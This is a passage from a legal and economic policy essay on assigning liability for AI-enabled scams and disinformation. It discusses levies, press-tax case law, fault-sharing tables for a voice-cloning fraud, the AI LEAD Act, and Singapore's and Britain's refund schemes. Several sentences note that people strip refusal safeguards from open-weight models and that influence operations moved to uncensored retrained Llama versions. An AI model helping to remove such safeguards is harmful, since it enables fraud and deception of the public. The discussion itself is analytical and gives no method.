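Marks help only with output from developers that add them. People who download an open-weight model can often switch the marking off, and a foreign service may never have added it. Waste schemes have the same problem with companies that sell products without registering or paying. The OECD calls this free-riding and recommends registers of producers, peer pressure and strict enforcement. Regulators can stop unregistered televisions at a port, but they can't do the same with model files because people download them over the internet. California's rule for websites that host models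 is the closest equivalent to a customs check, but it will miss copies that people share privately.

EPR also has a gap around exports, which AI would make worse because fakes cross borders in seconds. A used car may leave Germany for a country that never receives the German recycling fee, and governments have no working method for transferring the money. Similarly, if a French developer's customer used its model to deceive voters in Moldova, a French fund would have collected the levy, but the Moldovan election office would have to pay for the correction.

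A levy on hosted services would also raise their prices while downloaded models stayed free, which would encourage harmful users to switch. Harmless subscribers to the remaining services would then pay for some of the harm done with other models, as they would with average-cost pricing under residual liability. Legislators may still accept this because the fund would pay victims whether or not anyone could trace the fake, whereas under any liability rule a victim of an untraceable fake gets nothing from a developer.

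### Taxes on the press

In the United States, a levy on tools for making speech could also be unconstitutional. In 1971 Minnesota began taxing the paper and ink used by newspapers and magazines, and it later exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star and Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the tax down. It held that a state needs a compelling reason to tax the press differently from other businesses, and that raising money was not enough because Minnesota could have taxed all businesses alike. The Court also objected to the exemption because it left a few large papers paying nearly all of the tax, and a government could use such a tax to punish its critics.

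The similarity to Minnesota's tax is a problem for supporters of an AI levy. Minnesota taxed materials used to produce speech, and a voice or text model is arguably one. Exempting small developers from a levy seems sensible, but it would leave a handful of large companies paying, as Minnesota's $100,000 exemption did. The OECD maintains that an EPR fee is not a tax because it pays for a service, but that distinction might not persuade a court concerned that the state had singled out the press.

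A state could reasonably answer that a developer selling software to dentists and accountants is not a newspaper, even if some of its customers are newspapers. It could also argue that the levy has a more specific purpose than Minnesota's tax, because it would charge an industry for harm connected with its products, which a general business tax can't do. *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) also supports the state. Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television while exempting newspapers, and the Supreme Court upheld this because the tax was broad and did not depend on what the channels showed.

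A fee based on traced harm works best in the example, but it would be the hardest to defend in court because it depends on content, rising when a developer's users publish certain kinds of falsehood. In *Simon & Schuster v. New York Crime Victims Board* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a law that diverted criminals' earnings from books about their crimes into a fund for victims. The Court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in compensating victims from the proceeds of crime, but found that the law covered far too much speech. A levy would be safer if it counted only harm from wrongs that the law already punishes, such as fraud and defamation. A flat percentage of all AI revenue, like the gambling levy, would be safer still, but it would give a developer no reason to improve its safeguards.

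## Dividing the bill along the chain

A levy fund can compensate a victim without anyone deciding which company was responsible, but a court has to decide that. If several companies' products were used to make and spread the lie, the court also has to divide the damages among them.

Suppose an impersonator uses a voice app to clone a woman's voice, phones her elderly father and persuades him to transfer $1 million. The app company, which rents the voice model from its developer, is the deployer. The father sues and wins a judgment for the full sum. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the impersonator, who has only $20,000; 20% on the app company, which had ignored complaints about his account; and 10% on the developer, which ran no consent check.

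### Who covers the missing $680,000

The impersonator owes $700,000 and can pay $20,000 of it. Legislators have at least four ways of dealing with the rest.

| Rule | Impersonator pays | App company pays | Developer pays | Father receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $20,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $320,000 |
| The companies split the shortfall by fault | $20,000 | $653,000 | $327,000 | $1 million |
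| The developer covers the shortfall | $20,000 | $200,000 | $780,000 | $1 million |
| Fixed order of duties, app company first | $20,000 | $980,000 | $0 | $1 million |

If the companies split the shortfall by fault, the app company pays two thirds of it, because it was twice as much at fault as the developer. Under residual liability, the developer covers the shortfall. Under a fixed order, the law gives each company a list of duties, and the first company in line that breached one pays whatever the impersonator cannot. Both companies breached a duty here, and the app company is first in line, so it pays. If it had complied, the developer would have paid. If both had complied, the father would have received only $20,000.

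These rules also determine who buys safeguards. Suppose the app would otherwise lead to one such fraud a year, and either company could halve the risk for $200,000 a year. That would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. If each company pays only its own share, the safeguard saves the app company $100,000 and the developer $50,000, so neither buys it. If they split the shortfall by fault, it saves the app company $327,000 and the developer $163,000, so only the app company buys it. If the developer covers the shortfall, it saves $390,000 and becomes the buyer. (The jury might also assign less fault to a company that had the safeguard, which would give it a further reason to buy.)

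The choice of rule should therefore depend on which company has the better safeguards. The app company has the customer's payment details and receives the complaints. The developer may see only a stream of requests from the app, but a consent check built into its model would protect the public from users of every app that rents the model.

Traditionally, American states let a victim collect the whole judgment from any defendant at fault, and that defendant had to pursue the others for their shares. Many states have since limited this rule. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the whole sum only if it is more than 50% responsible, so the app company and the developer would owe just $300,000 between them.

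Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a company that is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. A consent check is meant to stop impersonators, so a court that followed this rule could hold the developer liable for up to $800,000.

### Developers and deployers under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would put most of the responsibility on the developer. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others, which covers both the app company and the impersonator.

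Under section 102, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it in a way that caused the harm. The impersonator meets the second condition if voice fraud is contrary to the product's intended use. A developer can make that clear by stating an intended use. Otherwise, a court has to infer one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product.

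The app company did neither of these things. It ignored complaints, and the bill does not make a deployer liable for that. The father could still sue it for negligence under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

Section 302 goes further and requires the court to dismiss the app company on request if the developer is part of the case and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the app company can owe everything the developer would have owed. It may then seek reimbursement from the developer, including its legal costs, but this right is worth little because it arises only in those two situations.

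The bill is least clear about cases where both companies contributed. Each is "jointly and severally liable," which normally means that the victim can collect the full damages from either. But the same sentence limits that liability to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." If a court gave more weight to the limit, the developer would owe the father $100,000, and nothing in the bill would cover the impersonator's unpaid share.

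### Singapore's fixed order

Singapore uses a fixed order to decide who covers losses from some phishing scams. In these scams, a scammer poses as a legitimate organization, obtains the victim's login details through a fake website and empties the account. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a chart from the telecoms regulator IMDA, sets out the steps. The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money, and it pays if it breached a duty, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If the bank complied but the telephone company breached one of its duties, such as filtering scam texts, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the customer gets nothing under the scheme. The regulators put the scheme into effect through guidelines on December 16, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024).

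This avoids any argument over percentages of fault, and each company knows in advance what it has to do. But a bank that missed one notification bears the whole loss even if the telephone company had no working filter. A company near the end of the line can be careless without paying for it, as long as those ahead of it are careless too.

The father would get nothing from this scheme, because it covers payments that the scammer makes without the customer's authority, and he sent the money himself. In *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, Deputy Prime Minister Gan (2026) put such transfers at 79% of scam cases in Singapore in the first half of 2025. He explained that even sophisticated systems struggle to distinguish them from ordinary transfers. Banks must hold or block, for at least 24 hours, transfers that rapidly drain a large balance,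 and this has inconvenienced some lawful customers. A developer that filters scripts has the same difficulty telling a scammer's script from an ordinary one.

Scam cases in Singapore fell from 26,563 in the first half of 2024 to 19,644 in the first half of 2025 and 16,821 in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The scheme began between the first two periods. But if only about a fifth of cases involve payments the victim did not make, the scheme probably explains little of the fall.

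### Britain's equal split

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending money. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, regardless of which was more careless. The father would qualify, but firms do not have to refund more than £85,000, a small fraction of his loss.

The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the scheme's first year for the regulator. Its *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that losses from comparable scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with the last nine months of 2023. The firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule improved the most. The consultancy takes this as a sign that the rule caused the fall, although firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway.

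Splitting the cost mattered because banks that received stolen money had generally refunded nothing before. Those banks can watch for suspicious patterns because they hold the account of the scammer, or of an accomplice who passes the money on. After the change, firms reported better monitoring of incoming payments, and several said the threat of financial loss was the main reason. Firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme were more likely to report significant new measures.

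Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme also raised firms' spending on prevention, claims handling and compliance by £44 million to £56 million a year, while their total refunds barely changed. For one firm, however, the increase in refunds equaled 2.6% of revenue. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, with no evidence that firms had left the market or that customers had become reckless. Victims received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

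The banks' trade association, UK Finance, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that take a long time to surface, such as romance fraud, whose victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realize they are being defrauded. The objection is serious because the main estimate counts only claims made within six months of the payment. The number of scams also began to rise again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of low-value purchase scams.

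An equal split would cost the app company and the developer $490,000 each in the father's case. The jury would not have to weigh their fault, but a developer with an excellent consent check would pay as much as one with none. British banks deal with each other constantly, so a careful bank gains over thousands of transfers from its lower share of fraud. A developer that supplies only a few apps would gain less reliably.

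The British rule also applies only to banks. A company that supplied the cloned voice pays nothing, and neither does a social network that carried the scammer's advertisement. The regulator wants technology and telephone companies to do more, and some people Frontier Economics interviewed expect the scheme to become less effective unless those companies have similar incentives. When disinformation takes nobody's money, as with a false election date, there is no bank transfer to refund.

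### Contracts and insurance

A judgment settles what each company owes the victim, but a contract between the companies can shift the cost. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses. If the app company had promised to indemnify the developer for claims over its customers' conduct, the developer could pay the father $780,000 and then bill the app company. Many polymer suppliers refused to sell to implant manufacturers without such a promise.

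The best-known indemnities in AI protect customers. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to cover business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. Those promises concern intellectual property, so they would not help an app company whose user committed fraud or defamed someone.

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would void any term in a developer's contract with a deployer, or in the terms users accept, that waives a right or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the product causes. An indemnity that requires the deployer to reimburse the developer might survive, because it changes who bears the cost without affecting the victim's claim. Small app companies would then pay for their suppliers' defects, and developers would have less reason to fix them. A legislature that wants developers to bear part of the cost would have to address indemnities explicitly, for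 example by allowing them only for the deployer's own carelessness.

An indemnity is worth only what the company that gives it can pay, and a small company usually relies on insurance to pay. Liability policies do not normally cover harm the policyholder intended, so an impersonator's insurer would not pay for his fraud. The policies can cover a company's carelessness about what its customers do. But since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

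Suppose the app company's policy has such a clause and the company has only $100,000. If the companies split the shortfall by fault, the developer's bill rises from $327,000 to $880,000. Under Singapore's fixed order, the father would get $120,000, because the telephone company in that scheme pays only if the bank has met its duties, not if the bank is bankrupt. Singapore can assume its banks will be able to pay, but a version for AI would need compulsory insurance or a rule that moved the unpaid sum to the next company.

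### Naming the user or paying

A legislature could also let each company avoid liability by identifying the next party in the chain. The developer would name the app company, the app company would name the impersonator, and a company that could name nobody would pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already treats shops and other distributors similarly. If no manufacturer or importer within the EU is known, a distributor is liable for a defective product unless it identifies one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

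Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to check who their customers are. ElevenLabs would have satisfied it in New Hampshire, because it traced the recording to its creator, Carpenter, who could name Kramer. But the rule has a perverse effect on compensation, because the father recovers $20,000 if the app company knows who the impersonator is and $1 million if it doesn't. Legislators could reduce this gap by requiring a company that names the user to pay a smaller share instead of nothing.

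Victims often cannot identify a company to ask for compensation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and noted which organizations had provided or deployed each system. Of these, 3,828 involved malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and disinformation. The records for 1,706 of those (45%) named neither a provider nor a deployer. The databases rely on press coverage, so the share could be higher among incidents that no journalist investigated. The study did not record how often anyone identified the user.

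Allmendinger and colleagues mainly study whether companies warn investors about such harms. Among the 1,901 incidents for which a listed company had filed reports before and after, 64 involved disinformation or surveillance. In 62 of those, the company mentioned that type of risk in neither report. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one reason is that harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim. Companies may also have failed to report a risk that did cost them money, but the filings give little sign that developers expect to pay much for disinformation.

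In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose sharing liability for financial deepfakes among creators, software developers and social networks, according to each party's duties. They concede that identifying some of these parties is a more fundamental problem than dividing the damages, because scammers are often anonymous and abroad.

A rule that rewards naming users would also affect people who have done nothing wrong, because a developer cannot know in advance who will lie and would have to identify everyone. In the earlier example, a voice service with 100,000 subscribers would collect identity documents from 99,000 harmless people so that it could name 1,000 harmful ones. The harmless group might include a satirist, a worker exposing an employer and a dissident whose government would want the list. A thief who broke into the service's records would get all the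 documents.

American law protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature after the state fined a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A rule that made developers either identify users or pay damages would not forbid anonymity, but few developers would offer it. Courts might treat such a rule much like Ohio's ban.

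The developer would also have little reason to protect a customer's identity. If it can avoid a $1 million claim by handing over a name, it will do so as soon as a politician complains. English law partly solves this problem for defamatory posts. The Defamation Act 2013 gives a website a defense for what its users write, but the website can lose it by ignoring a complaint about a post whose author the complainant cannot identify. The website must contact the author. If the author gives the website a name and address but refuses to let it pass them on, the website keeps its defense, and the complainant has to ask a court to order disclosure.

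In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set conditions for orders to identify anonymous authors. A plaintiff has to try to notify the author and produce evidence for the claim, and the judge then weighs the strength of the case against the author's right to speak anonymously. These protections would suit a voice service. A legislature could also require identification only from customers who copy a real person's voice, and exempt people who use a standard synthetic voice or a text model.

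### Downloaded models and the people who change them

The developer of a downloadable model could never pass a claim on by naming the user, because it has no accounts and cannot see or recall the copies in use. If the impersonator had run such a model on his own laptop, there would also have been no app company to share the liability. Suppose the jury then put 90% of the fault on him and 10% on the developer. The developer would owe $100,000 if each party paid only its own share, but $980,000 if it had to cover whatever he didn't pay, or pay for any user it could not name.

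The impersonator may be using an app built by one person on a model whose safeguards someone else removed. The AI LEAD Act might not make the person who removed the safeguards responsible, though doing so seems fair. People remove safeguards from open models so often that the developer could have anticipated it, so the change may not count as a substantial modification. That would make whoever removed them harder to hold liable. A court could avoid this result by deciding that someone who removes safeguards has produced a new system and is therefore its developer.

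European rules have a similar gap. Under the revised directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who retrains a model as the provider of a new one only if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Lui and Miglionico add that companies that retrain a model through the developer's online interface can conceal their identity, and that the AI Act barely addresses who is responsible for the resulting harm.

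The revised directive exempts open-source software only if it is non-commercial. According to the preamble, supplying software in return for personal data is commercial if the supplier uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. This puts the cost on a business that has revenue and can choose another model. The directive would not help the father, whose loss is purely financial.

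The AI Act exempts open-source AI systems from most of its requirements, but not from the duty to mark their output. A volunteer group that releases a voice generator in Europe therefore has to build in a mark, even though it would owe no damages under the product liability rules and anyone could later switch the mark off.

### Developers abroad

Victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer even if a court finds it liable. Sections 401 to 403 of the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States before making its system available there. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and agree in writing to accept legal papers, and the Attorney General would publish a register of agents. If a developer deployed its system without appointing an agent, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the deployment.

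An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit but does not have to hold any money. The father could serve his papers, win and still have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Requiring a bond would help with companies that want American customers, but would do little about a group that posts a model for free on a foreign website.

The rule that an American deployer must pay an unreachable developer's share is more useful. An app company building on a foreign model would risk owing both shares, so it would have a reason to choose a supplier that could pay or to add safeguards itself. Without the rule, foreign and open models would have a price advantage because nobody could collect damages from their developers. The EU's directive similarly lets victims claim against the importer of a foreign product or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Someone who downloads a model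 directly from a foreign website may have no importer to sue.

### Where the misuse goes

Opponents of developer liability argue that it would drive misuse to models that no court can reach. Some operations have already moved to modified open-weight models. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University identified 686 accounts on X that were posting automated political messages, mostly supporting Republicans. The network first used OpenAI's models, then switched to Dolphin, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 retrained not to refuse requests. In 2025, Recorded Future, a security company, reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services.

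Developer liability did not cause either operation to move, because it did not yet exist in any form that would have affected them. They may have wanted to avoid refusals, detection or the cost of a subscription. Other operations stayed with hosted models, including the Iranian operatives who invented reporters in 2026 and used ChatGPT, although free models without safeguards had been available for years. Hosted models are probably more convenient, and often better.

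Nobody knows what share of disinformation operations use hosted services rather than downloadable models. OpenAI can report the misuse it finds on its own servers, but the developer of a downloadable model learns of misuse only if an outsider investigates. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share that use hosted services.

Britain's refund scheme provides a rough measure of how much wrongdoing might move elsewhere. Losses within the scheme fell by £73 million a year, while losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the scheme does not cover, rose by £39 million a year from 2023. If that whole increase came from scammers moving out of the scheme's reach, it would cancel about half of the gain. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, so the true share is likely to be smaller. With OxyContin, by contrast, many users switched to heroin and total deaths did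 not fall.

A safeguard can remain worthwhile even if some people move elsewhere to avoid it. The consent check in the earlier example costs $1 per clone and prevents $1.60 of harm on the service. If a quarter of that harm moves to downloaded models, the check still prevents $1.20 of harm overall. If more than 37.5% moves, the check is no longer worth its cost to the public, although a developer that owed damages for harm on its own service would still buy it.
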